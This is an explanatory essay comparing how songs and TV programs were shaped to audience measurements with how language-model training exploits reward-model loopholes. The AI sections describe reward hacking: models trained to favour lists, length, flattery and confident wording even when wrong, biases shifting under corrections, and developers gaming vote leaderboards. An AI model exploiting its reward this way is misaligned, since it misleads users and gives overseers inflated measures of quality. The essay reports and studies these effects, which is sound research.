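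Slocum and colleagues tested the method on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. After ordinary DPO, the model's stories about a doctor often reused the same name and family relationship. With η at twice β, the stories varied more and contained far fewer broken words than when the researchers made the DPO model choose less likely words. Quality fell when they increased variety further, and the best results came from settings well short of matching raters' proportions.

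Other methods change the preference data. According to *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), one method favors preferred answers that differ from one another, and another records similarly good answers as ties instead of forcing a choice between them.

A better variety score doesn't guarantee more useful variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested DPO as a way to diversify teaching materials. DPO cut the average similarity of the output by 16%, but only 76% of the math problems one Llama model wrote after this training were solvable. Two of nine task types still made up 96% of the acceptable problems.

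Users can recover some variety without retraining a model. Zhang and colleagues made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by asking for several answers at once, with a probability for each. This takes more computing than asking for a single answer and can lower quality in weaker models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers worked about as well.

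Supervised fine-tuning can also restore variety if the examples are varied enough. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two of a model's answers to the same survey question matched, and divided this by how often two people's answers matched. Three of the four small models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers matched much more often than people's did. After enough training on real survey responses, all four models had ratios close to 1.

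On programming problems, the models' ratios to the human level ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before training, and training moved them toward 1 from either direction. Imitation therefore doesn't always narrow a model's output. The heavy loss in Olmo's Think branch probably came more from learning from only two AI models than from imitation itself. But this remedy requires many human answers to the same kind of task, and a model that learns to match the range of people's answers may also learn their mistakes.

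## Songs and programs shaped to the way they are measured

Most audience measurements cover only part of a work or part of a year. A telephone survey plays a few seconds of a song, a streaming service counts a play after half a minute, and a ratings company may survey a city for only a few months a year. This gives producers a reason to put their best material into the part that is measured.

A producer can raise a score by giving the audience something it prefers, by exploiting a quirk in how the score is measured, or by falsifying the record. A change that serves a real preference should still raise the score when the whole song or the whole year is measured. A better chorus would still please listeners, but a station that moved a special program from December to November to catch a survey would gain nothing. Falsifying the record, by misreporting what aired or who watched it, can raise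 a score without changing the work or its audience.

### Testing songs by their hooks

In call-out research, a radio station plays listeners short excerpts of songs over the telephone and asks what they think of them. The excerpt is usually the hook, the catchiest part of the song. People can rate about 30 hooks in one session before they lose concentration, according to RadioILOVEIT, a site for radio programmers. Playing 30 ten-second hooks takes five minutes, while playing 30 four-minute songs would take two hours.

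*Has Callout Become the New Request Line?* (Ross, 2003) explains that radio stations used call-out research to hear from people who would never buy a single or call to request a song. In 1977, a radio programmer could learn from call-out that "The Chain", a Fleetwood Mac album track, was as strong as the band's singles. Stations use the results to decide how often to play each song.

A hook test can't show whether the verses are dull or the introduction drives people away. People who know the song can use the hook to recall the rest, but people who don't can judge only the excerpt. Early enthusiasm can also mislead. Edison Research (2004) reported that active listeners' first reactions often didn't match the wider audience's later response, and that many songs faded a few weeks after a strong start.

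Record companies catered to these telephone tests, known as call-out, by including a ready-made "call-out hook" on some promotional singles. But choosing an excerpt doesn't change the song, and there is little evidence that songwriters wrote differently because of call-out. Popular songs had memorable choruses long before stations tested them by telephone, and a good chorus helps a song in many other ways. The effect of call-out on what stations played is much clearer.

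### Shorter introductions

Hubert Léveillé Gauvin, a music theorist at Ohio State University, analyzed 303 American top-10 singles from 1986 to 2015 for *Drawing listener attention in popular music* (2018). The average time before the singer came in fell from 23 seconds in 1986 to five in 2015, according to The Music Network's *Instrumental openings are shrinking in the age of streaming*.

*Has music streaming killed the instrumental intro?* (Crane, 2017) reports other changes too. Tempos rose by about 8%, titles became shorter, and singers reached the title about 18% sooner after they began singing. In Starship's "Nothing's Gonna Stop Us Now" (1987), the lyrics begin after about 22 seconds, and the title comes more than a minute into the song. Maroon 5's "Sugar" (2015) has an introduction half as long and reaches its title within 40 seconds.

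Léveillé Gauvin suggests that artists compete for the attention of listeners who can freely skip songs. *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms* (2020) reports that skipping is most common at the start of a song, falls sharply, and rises again near the end.

An early skip can also keep a play from being counted, because streaming services such as Spotify generally count one only after 30 seconds. Britain's Official Charts Company uses the same threshold, according to PowerGold's *Callout Research Tips Part 3*, so a listener who leaves after 31 seconds adds as much to the chart as one who hears the whole song. PowerGold reports that 150 streams count as one sale, with a limit of ten plays per person per day. A single fan would therefore need 15 days to add the equivalent of one sale, but 150 people could do it by each listening for half a minute.

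The 30-second rule gives artists a reason to keep people listening for that long, but it doesn't by itself explain why introductions became so short, because singers already came in before 30 seconds on average in 1986. A long introduction hurts the artist only if it makes people skip.

The timing also counts against streaming as the main cause. Spotify opened in the United States in 2011, so it can't explain any shortening in the first 25 years of the study. Léveillé Gauvin told Crane that streaming and the skip button could not account for all the changes, and pointed out that compact discs had already made skipping much easier than it was with vinyl or cassettes. Faster tempos and shorter introductions could also reflect a change in musical fashion.

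Léveillé Gauvin's second study tested the idea more directly. It paired 60 popular songs from 2015 with 60 less popular songs by the same artists. If attention-grabbing features won plays, they should have been more common in the popular songs, but the results supported none of the hypotheses. This weakens the case for streaming as the cause but doesn't rule it out. If artists shortened all their introductions, the paired songs would have similar ones, and 60 pairs could be too few to detect a small effect.

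Later figures don't show a simple continued decline. Hit Songs Deconstructed, a service that analyzes hits for songwriters, gives an average introduction of 14 seconds for American top-10 songs between 2016 and September 2021, almost three times Léveillé Gauvin's earlier figure. The two sources probably define an introduction differently, so the gap is weak evidence that introductions grew longer while streaming was at its height. Léveillé Gauvin stopped counting when a voice entered, but other analysts may count everything before the first verse, including any singing.

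Listeners do seem to respond to voices. Kaneshiro, Ruan and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Listener Engagement with Popular Songs Using Large-Scale Music Discovery Data*, studied 188 million searches on Shazam, an app that identifies music playing nearby. Searches for 20 of the biggest hits of 2015 increased after the vocals began and again after the first chorus began. A search shows curiosity rather than liking, but these people were not in a music test. An artist who brings the voice in earlier may therefore be adapting to a real preference, at least among people hearing the song for the first time.

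### The loudness war

The "loudness war" is the competition to make each new recording sound louder than its rivals at the same volume setting. Because a digital recording has a maximum level, engineers first use dynamic range compression to reduce the difference between loud and quiet moments, then raise the overall level. A stronger form of compression, called limiting, holds the peaks just below the maximum.

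*8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (2026) compares releases of Nirvana's "Something in the Way". In a 1991 master (the finished version from which copies are made), the highest peak is 17.8 decibels above the average level, or nearly eight times its amplitude. In the choruses of a 2021 remaster, the peaks are all at nearly the same level, close to the maximum.

The belief that loud records sell better goes back to jukeboxes, according to Sound On Sound's *Loudness Wars*. People in the American record business noticed that louder singles tended to sell better. Nobody adjusts a jukebox's volume between records, so a louder single stands out. But people in the bar might not prefer it to other singles played at the same volume.

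Vickers, an audio engineer, reviewed the evidence in a 2011 journal article and questioned whether loudness correlated significantly with sales rank or listeners' preferences. Kevin Gross, another audio engineer, welcomed the finding in a comment on the article but warned that Vickers already opposed the loudness war and might not have been highly motivated to look for evidence in its favor. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, since well-funded artists may have both louder masters and better promotion. A label could test the effect of loudness by randomly giving customers different masters of the same song.

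Listening tests have not clearly supported the critics either. *Perceptual effects of dynamic range compression in popular music* compares original recordings with more heavily compressed remasters. Listeners showed no preference for the originals and heard no difference in depth, but they gave inconsistent answers when they heard the same music again, so the test could have missed a small preference. Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde note in *Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations* that listeners in some tests even prefer compressed music.

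How much the music itself changed is also disputed. Deruty argues in *'Dynamic Range' and the Loudness War* that popular music has become louder without becoming less dynamic. If loudness attracts attention without making a song better, it is a surface cue, as length or formatting can be in a language model's answer. The evidence that loudness increases sales is weak, so labels may have competed for years over a feature that brought them little benefit.

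Changes in technology fit the timing of the rise in loudness better than any new way of measuring audiences. Hit records grew louder from about 1989 to 2004, and more slowly after that, according to ArtsJournal's *Why Music Seems So Much Louder Today*. Sound On Sound says the arrival of the CD greatly accelerated the competition to make records louder. The desire for volume is older than the CD. Devine, a historian of recorded sound, describes how record companies presented loud playback as part of realism, because music that was too quiet seemed less like a live performance.

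Streaming services have since removed much of the advantage of a loud master by adjusting tracks to a similar volume, a process called normalization. Spotify recommends a loudness of −14 on the LUFS scale, which measures perceived loudness. If one master measures −8 and another −14, the service can turn the first down by six decibels so both sound about equally loud. This removes the louder master's extra volume but doesn't undo any damage from compression.

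Many people still make loud masters. *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (Mourgela, Quinton and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 150,000 masters that users, mostly amateurs, had uploaded to a checking service. About 79% were louder than Spotify recommends, and 92% were louder than Apple Music recommends. Clipping occurs when a signal exceeds the maximum level, and it can cause distortion. About 57% of the masters showed some clipping, compared with 31% of the unmastered mixes.

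These figures suggest that a habit can outlast the reason for it, but they don't prove it. Some producers may like the sound of heavy compression, and *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* points out that many players and apps bypass normalization or apply it inconsistently. Mourgela and colleagues also had no comparable sample from before normalization, so amateur masters could have been even louder then. The slowdown in hit records after 2004 began before Spotify existed, so Spotify's normalization can't have started it.

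### Special programs for the sweeps

For decades, American ratings companies measured most local television audiences with diaries in which households wrote down what they watched. Collecting and checking the diaries was expensive, so the companies concentrated this work in four-week periods called sweeps. The main sweeps were in November, February, May and July. In the 1989–90 season, for example, two of them ran November 1–28 and January 31–February 27 (Webster and Lichty, *Ratings Analysis*, 1991).

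Stations used these ratings to set the price of local advertising in the months that followed. Suppose advertisers pay $100 per rating point and a program normally has a rating of 10, so an advertisement costs $1,000. If the station runs a special during the sweeps and the rating rises to 12, it can ask for $1,200. Once the rating returns to 10, advertisers are paying $120 per point.

Television stations exploited the assumption that ratings from the four-week sweeps represented the rest of the season. Networks saved miniseries, major films and celebrity guests for the sweeps, and local news programs ran sensational investigations. People really watched these programs, so the ratings could be accurate for those four weeks without representing the rest of the season.

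The timing strongly suggests that the ratings caused this pattern, because the companies published the dates in advance and viewers had no reason to want better programs in exactly those weeks. Some strong programming would probably have appeared in November anyway, soon after the new season began. A better test would compare cities where viewing was measured differently. By 1989–90 Arbitron, one of the two main ratings companies, had meters in 14 large markets that provided daily figures. If the sweeps were the cause, local stations in those markets should have concentrated their specials less in the sweeps weeks. But ratings there still relied on diaries for viewers' age and sex, and the networks made one schedule for the whole country.

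Some stations went further and tried to inflate their ratings, which the industry called hypoing. Webster and Lichty describe it as illegal. Ratings companies watched for unusual activities during the sweeps and could describe the offense in their published report or leave out the station's ratings.

Other tactics could make a diary more accurate. Radio listeners had to remember which station they had heard, so a memorable slogan could help a station get credit for listening that really took place. Stations promoted their slogans, registered them with Arbitron, and sometimes went to court over phrases such as "More Music". Station staff also traveled to Arbitron's offices to look through the diaries for listeners whom the company hadn't credited to them.

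Viewers could also falsify the record. Nielsen's household meters of the 1970s recorded which channel a set was on, but not whether anyone was watching. Levine (1978), in *Counting Heads*, describes a man who left his set on for about 50 hours a week to support his favorite shows, even when he was out. He was unlikely to save a show alone, because one household in a sample of 1,170 could change a program's rating by less than a tenth of a point.

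### Misspelled program titles

On the Friday before Memorial Day in 2017, when many people were away from home, NBC reported its evening news to Nielsen as "NBC Nitely News". Nielsen's automated system treated it as a separate program, according to *In TV Ratings Game, Networks Try to Dissguys Bad Newz from Nielsen* (Flint, 2017). This kept a weak night out of the average for *NBC Nightly News*. If a newscast has 8 million viewers on four nights and 6 million on the fifth, leaving out the fifth raises its average from 7.6 million to 8 million.

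All three major networks misspelled the titles of their evening newscasts in the 2016–17 season, NBC 14 times, CBS 12 times and ABC seven times. In June 2017 NBC changed its title for a whole week, which reduced ABC's lead for the season from 33,000 viewers to 12,000, according to TheWrap's *Why ‘NBC Nightly News’ Was Retitled Last Week*. NBC argued that sports coverage had left only one night on which all three newscasts would be rated, so the week's average would be misleading. ABC replied that three of NBC's five broadcasts had aired with normal coverage.

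In this case, the measurement system almost certainly caused the change, because the misspelling appeared in the data sent to Nielsen and had no purpose for viewers. It falsified the record, even though Nielsen tolerated it. News executives told Flint that they used the higher averages only for publicity and that advertisers could still get the accurate figures. But Billie Gold of the advertising company Dentsu said clients were surprised when her estimates were much lower than the networks' claims.

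Networks found other ways to raise a show's average rating. CBS labeled reruns of the drama *Bull* as "encore" broadcasts, so Nielsen left them out of the show's season average. *Saturday Night Live* usually ran all its national advertisements in the first hour of its 90 minutes. Nielsen counted viewers only up to the last national break, so the final half-hour, when many people stopped watching, didn't lower the rating. This placement took advantage of Nielsen's rule without giving the company any false information.

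Nielsen had long allowed networks to exclude broadcasts in special circumstances, such as Christmas or a live sports event that replaced the program in part of the country. When complaints about misspellings increased, it arranged a meeting with the industry and said it would deal directly with networks that broke the agreed policy. A person familiar with Nielsen's rules told TheWrap that NBC hadn't broken them. The practice continued, and in 2020 CBS misspelled the title of its Friday evening news every week from the start of June through July 24, according to Adweek.

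In 2015 NBC persuaded almost a dozen local stations to repeat the evening news after 2 a.m., which added viewers to the original broadcast's total. After a rival network told advertisers about the repeats, many complained that they didn't want to pay for that audience. NBC said it soon stopped airing them.

### When the instrument changes

Ratings companies can also close loopholes by replacing their measurement method, but this can change the ratings in unexpected ways. Arbitron replaced radio diaries in several large American cities with the Portable People Meter, a device that listeners carry. Measured listening to many stations serving Black and Hispanic audiences then fell significantly, the economist Jonathan Levy writes in the preface to *Rating the Audience* (Balnaves, O’Regan and Goldsmith, 2011).

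Station owners said that Arbitron's samples contained too few minority listeners and too few homes with only mobile phones. The meters also cost more than diaries, so Arbitron used smaller samples. The company said the new figures were more accurate and detailed. The lower ratings alone couldn't settle the argument, because they could have meant either that the diaries had overcounted these audiences or that the meters were undercounting them. The owners feared that lower ratings would drive advertisers away and threaten the stations' survival, which could have happened even if people were listening as much as before. In 2010 the two sides agreed on larger samples and better coverage of mobile-only homes.

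## Surface features that raise a reward model's score

A reward model can have loopholes too. Network staff had to notice that a misspelled title would help their average, but training can exploit a loophole that nobody has noticed, because it makes thousands of small adjustments to a language model, each favoring whatever scored well. These adjustments usually improve the model at first. To find out when they stop helping, researchers need to measure the actual quality of its answers throughout training, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive.

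### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

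They optimized by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the researchers measured the KL divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the average gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

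best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes the gains fade sooner. The table shows the first curve for made-up values, with α at 1:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
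| 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 | 2.40 |

With β at 0.2, choosing from about 1,400 answers gives the best true result. Choosing from more makes the true result worse, even though the smaller reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

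The decline must occur because the reward model becomes less reliable as answers become more unusual. Random error in the reward model can't explain it, since random error never made the label's chosen songs worse in the earlier example. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the comparison data, a reward model can learn that longer is better at any length, and training can then make answers longer than is useful.

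Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. Larger models gained less from training because they started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

The KL penalty, which is supposed to prevent this problem, did not improve the gold score that the language model reached at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

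The gold model was the same kind of network as the models trained to imitate it, so they may have shared blind spots that human raters would have exposed. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people need. For both reasons, the problem could be worse with real raters.

### What later experiments changed

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that the curve Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fit these methods well.

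Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The data experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The square root of log M fitted the best gold scores closely. Plain log M fitted almost as well in most of the tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain were proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

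The rule also implies that developers should let a model's distance from its starting point grow no faster than log M. Beyond that, there is no more information about preferences to guide further optimization. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, and they have not yet tested the rule with human raters or full training runs.

Developers can pause training partway through, have raters compare the model's current answers, and train a new reward model on those comparisons. This may help more than collecting a larger number of comparisons at the start. By Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

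### From a mild preference to a strong bias

A surface cue reaches a language model's output in three steps, even if the raters make no mistakes. First, the cue correlates with quality in the comparison data; for example, better-informed answers tend to be longer. The reward model then learns to score answers with the cue more highly, because this helps it predict which answers raters chose. Finally, training the language model against those scores makes the cue more common without the quality that used to accompany it.

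Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this process in five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature, so that both versions had the same traces of rewriting. Reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

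When answers were rewritten to differ only in whether they used a list, reward models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. In the models' training data, when only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The rate may have been higher for the rewritten answers because lists were more noticeable when nothing else differed.

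Jargon and vagueness are better evidence of a learned bias. Raters chose the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training data. Yet on the rewritten pairs for jargon, and on those for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. Across all five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices averaged −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices.

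Some of this exaggeration would occur even with a perfect reward model. A model that had learned the 54.4% preference for jargon exactly would still score the answer with jargon higher whenever two answers were otherwise equal. By the same arithmetic as in the 60/40 example, training with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 would then raise the share of answers with jargon from half to about 85%.

### Lists, length and confident wording

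Very little data is needed to teach a reward model a format. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with 71,600 comparisons, filtered out those that contained bold text or lists, and then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the other did not. They tested the resulting reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in format. A model without a bias would choose the formatted version 50% of the time:

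| Added examples, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition was about 100 pairs. These pairs were unusually efficient at teaching the format because the formatted answer always won and the two answers differed in little else. In ordinary data, the same cue would be mixed with many real differences in quality. Still, the result shows that a bias can come from a part of the data too small for most quality checks to detect.

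Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a Llama model with DPO. The Llama model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after training, even with the reward model trained without the added examples. Adding a list to an answer is easier than improving its content, so training can raise the score faster by adding lists.

AI judges can have stronger format preferences than people. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a link 87% of the time. People also favored bold text and lists, but less strongly, and they showed no preference for links or emojis. Replacing human raters with an AI judge may therefore reward surface features that people don't favor.

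Length is the best-documented cue, and developers have worked hard to remove its effect on scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each wrong answer was paired first with a correct answer of about 170 words, then with a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older reward model did no better than guessing when the correct answer was short, but often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for long answers, which may have taught them to score long answers lower.

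All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Putting the same phrase before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A reader might reasonably prefer a correct answer without the hedge, but a reward model that ranks a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one trains a language model to sound sure whether or not it is right.

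People can make similar mistakes. Wu and Aji (2025) found in *Style Over Substance* that evaluators rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Evaluators can easily notice brevity and bad grammar without knowing the facts they would need to spot a factual error.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

To stop a reward model from rewarding a surface cue, Fein and colleagues found the pattern of activity inside the model that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The method reduced the biases for length, confident wording and answer order, with little loss of general accuracy. It worked less well for flattery and for a preference for particular language models' writing styles, which a single pattern did not capture.

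A correction that works on the reward model may still fail in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each word fragment it wrote. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 fragments to 170, as intended, and scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less reliable for predicting whether it was right.

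The researchers repeated each setting four times, and models trained without the length penalty showed none of these changes, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them. The researchers explain the changes as bias substitution, in which a model that loses one source of reward exploits another. Hedges add length, so the penalty discourages them, and the reward model already favored confident answers. The small rise in stated confidence supports this explanation but can't account for the whole loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts.

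Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases and concluded that none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it. Most tests use a fixed set of answers, while the trained model produces new ones. The researchers proved that a successful correction and a harmful one can get identical results on a fixed set, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward, then checking the accuracy, length, confidence and flattery of its answers together.

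One published correction for length bias reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole prompt set. But within individual prompts, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. The correlation within prompts is the one that matters, because training compares answers to the same prompt.

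Length corrections have also had mixed results in direct training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction changed the balance between KL divergence and quality but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

### Accurate rankings and broken text

In the most extreme case, a model becomes very good at ranking answers while losing the ability to write them. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained language models directly on ranked answers, without a separate reward model. In the main experiment, a Llama 2 model learned from lists of four answers about driving, ranked by how serious their physical consequences would be. On 600 new lists, it gave the best answer the highest score 99.5% of the time. When the researchers asked it to write, almost every answer turned into endless repetition of the fragment "textt".

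This can happen because the training objective uses only differences between scores. The researchers found that training shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction for good and bad answers. The shift made both kinds of answer much less probable but barely changed the gap between them, so the objective did little to stop it. Eventually the shift made one irrelevant fragment more probable than any sensible word. Adding the same shift to an untrained model also caused collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not, which is strong evidence that the shift caused the collapse during training.

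Fourteen of 17 starting models collapsed under this objective, but ordinary DPO did not cause collapse, even with three times the usual training. This is because DPO at its usual setting mostly stops increasing the preferred answer's lead once it reaches about 0.3 units of log-probability per word fragment, while this objective kept increasing the lead until it reached about 42.

A milder form of the problem may be more common. Li and colleagues compared models from 17 training runs on general-purpose data and found that those that ranked new answers more accurately tended to write worse ones, with a rank correlation of about −0.78. Two outside reward models judged the writing, so the figure depends partly on their biases. The runs also used different objectives and settings, some harsher than developers would normally choose. Still, the result suggests that accuracy on new comparisons, the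 usual check for overfitting, is a poor check for overoptimization.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Developers also optimize for people's votes directly. Arena's public site ranks models by visitors' votes. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to adopt whatever style wins votes.

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then behind the site, began to adjust for style. It added differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry calculation to separate their effects from each model's rating. A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings and 0.020 for lists. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

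These coefficients show which features correlated with winning, not which ones caused it. If a model's answers are longer because they contain more information, the adjustment unfairly lowers its score. Arena makes the same point about tone, since cheerful answers may also be better ones. The rankings with and without the adjustment are therefore both useful, and a large gap between them is a reason to look more closely at a model.

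*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized Chatbot Arena for letting some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. One company tested 27 before a release. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

Arena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. The objection is fair. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires versions whose scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Arena put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in.

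New votes remove only the part of the advantage that came from luck. If one version wins because visitors prefer its longer or more cheerful answers, it will keep winning. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's team called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences. That is true only to the extent that quick votes reflect how good an answer is.

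Under Arena's 2026 policy, developers may still test several versions before a release. Scores from private tests now count as preliminary until enough visitors have voted on the released model. If a company gives the public early access on the site, it must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

### When most raters prefer substance

The best evidence that raters can look past length and flattery comes from Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which analyzes about 50,000 votes on 51 models, collected from people in Britain and the United States up to June 2026. Participants talked to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice and then picked a winner. The more effective answer won without help from length or flattery about 2.5 times as often as a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering.

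The report also estimates how much each feature changed an answer's odds of winning. A ratio above 1 means that the feature helped. The second column adjusts for the overall strength of the two models, because a weak model may also happen to flatter people more:

| Feature, one standard deviation higher | All votes together | Adjusted for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 |
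| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Wordiness | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A ratio of 1.28 means a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, and 1.12 means 53%. Wordy answers did slightly worse, and so did suitably cautious answers, which had a ratio of 0.91. Reward models' bias against hedging may therefore come partly from people.

Prolific supplies raters to AI developers, so it benefits from the conclusion that ordinary people have good judgment. The results are hard to check because Prolific does not release the conversations. Language models also scored the features, and AI judges have biases. This scoring method may explain why length helped on Arena but not here. Arena counted tokens, while a language model asked to rate wordiness may mark down only padding.

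Even if the figures are right, a reward model trained on such votes could still be easy to exploit. As a rough illustration, if the rewards are the natural logarithms of the adjusted ratios, one standard deviation of extra substance is worth 0.25 and one of extra flattery is worth 0.11. If the two vary independently along bell curves, optimal training with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 would raise average substance by 2.5 standard deviations and average flattery by 1.1. The trained model's typical answer would be more flattering than about 86% of the starting model's answers, although raters cared more than twice as much about substance.

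Real training would probably do worse than this, because a model can't always improve the substance of its answers. When it doesn't know the answer to a question, it can still praise the person who asked. A reward model trained on all the votes without adjusting for model strength would also overvalue flattery, since more than half of flattery's apparent effect came from differences between models.

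Surface cues decide more votes as models become equally capable. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided by such cues rose from 6.6% in mid-2025 toward 9% in 2026. It found no sign that newer models flattered people more. It attributes the rise to raters needing some other reason to choose when two answers are about equally useful.

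## Whether audience selection lowered quality

A song or program can win approval partly through surface cues and still be better than the one it replaced. The evidence on whether audience selection improved or worsened music and television comes from experts and from audiences' considered judgments.

### Music bred by its listeners

The most direct experiment on audience selection, reported in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012), began with noise. The researchers' program, DarwinTunes, kept a population of 100 computer-generated sound loops, each eight seconds long. Visitors to a website rated the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". Each time visitors had rated 20 loops, the program paired up the ten best as parents and mixed the musical elements of each pair, with random mutations, to create 20 new loops that replaced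 the old ones (Imperial College London, *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*, 2012).

The researchers required every loop to have four bars of four beats and use the standard Western 12-tone scale, according to Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012). They avoided the sounds of real instruments because a listener who hated accordions, for example, might reject a good tune.

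Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 people gave 85,533 ratings to about 50,000 loops. Each loop averaged only about 1.7 ratings, so a single listener's mood could determine whether it had offspring. Selection can still work because such errors tend to cancel out over many generations.

Scores could have risen during the experiment because the visitors or their standards changed, so the researchers ran a separate test of whether the loops had improved. According to New Atlas, they drew 2,000 loops at random from the whole history of the experiment and asked people to rate them without knowing which generation they came from. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then leveled off.

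Software also measured chord clarity and rhythmic complexity. Both traits were associated with higher ratings and stopped changing at about the same time as appeal, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*.

One possible explanation is that the loops had become as pleasing as eight-second loops can be. But when the researchers estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity would appeal to listeners most, they found that the loops had not reached it. They then used the Price equation, which divides the change from one generation to the next into the effect of selection and the effect of imperfect inheritance. If every pair of parents has the same number of offspring, the equation can be written as

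change in average appeal = (parents' average − old average) + (offspring's average − parents' average)

Suppose the chosen parents are 0.3 points more appealing than the average loop. If mixing and mutation make their offspring 0.1 points less appealing than the parents, the average still rises by 0.2 points. If the offspring are 0.3 points less appealing, the average stops rising, even though listeners are choosing just as well as before.

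MacCallum and colleagues concluded that the second problem, a growing loss between parents and offspring, caused most of the slowdown. Scientific American gives two likely reasons: mixing two loops can separate elements that sound good only together, and random changes can easily spoil a delicate musical structure.

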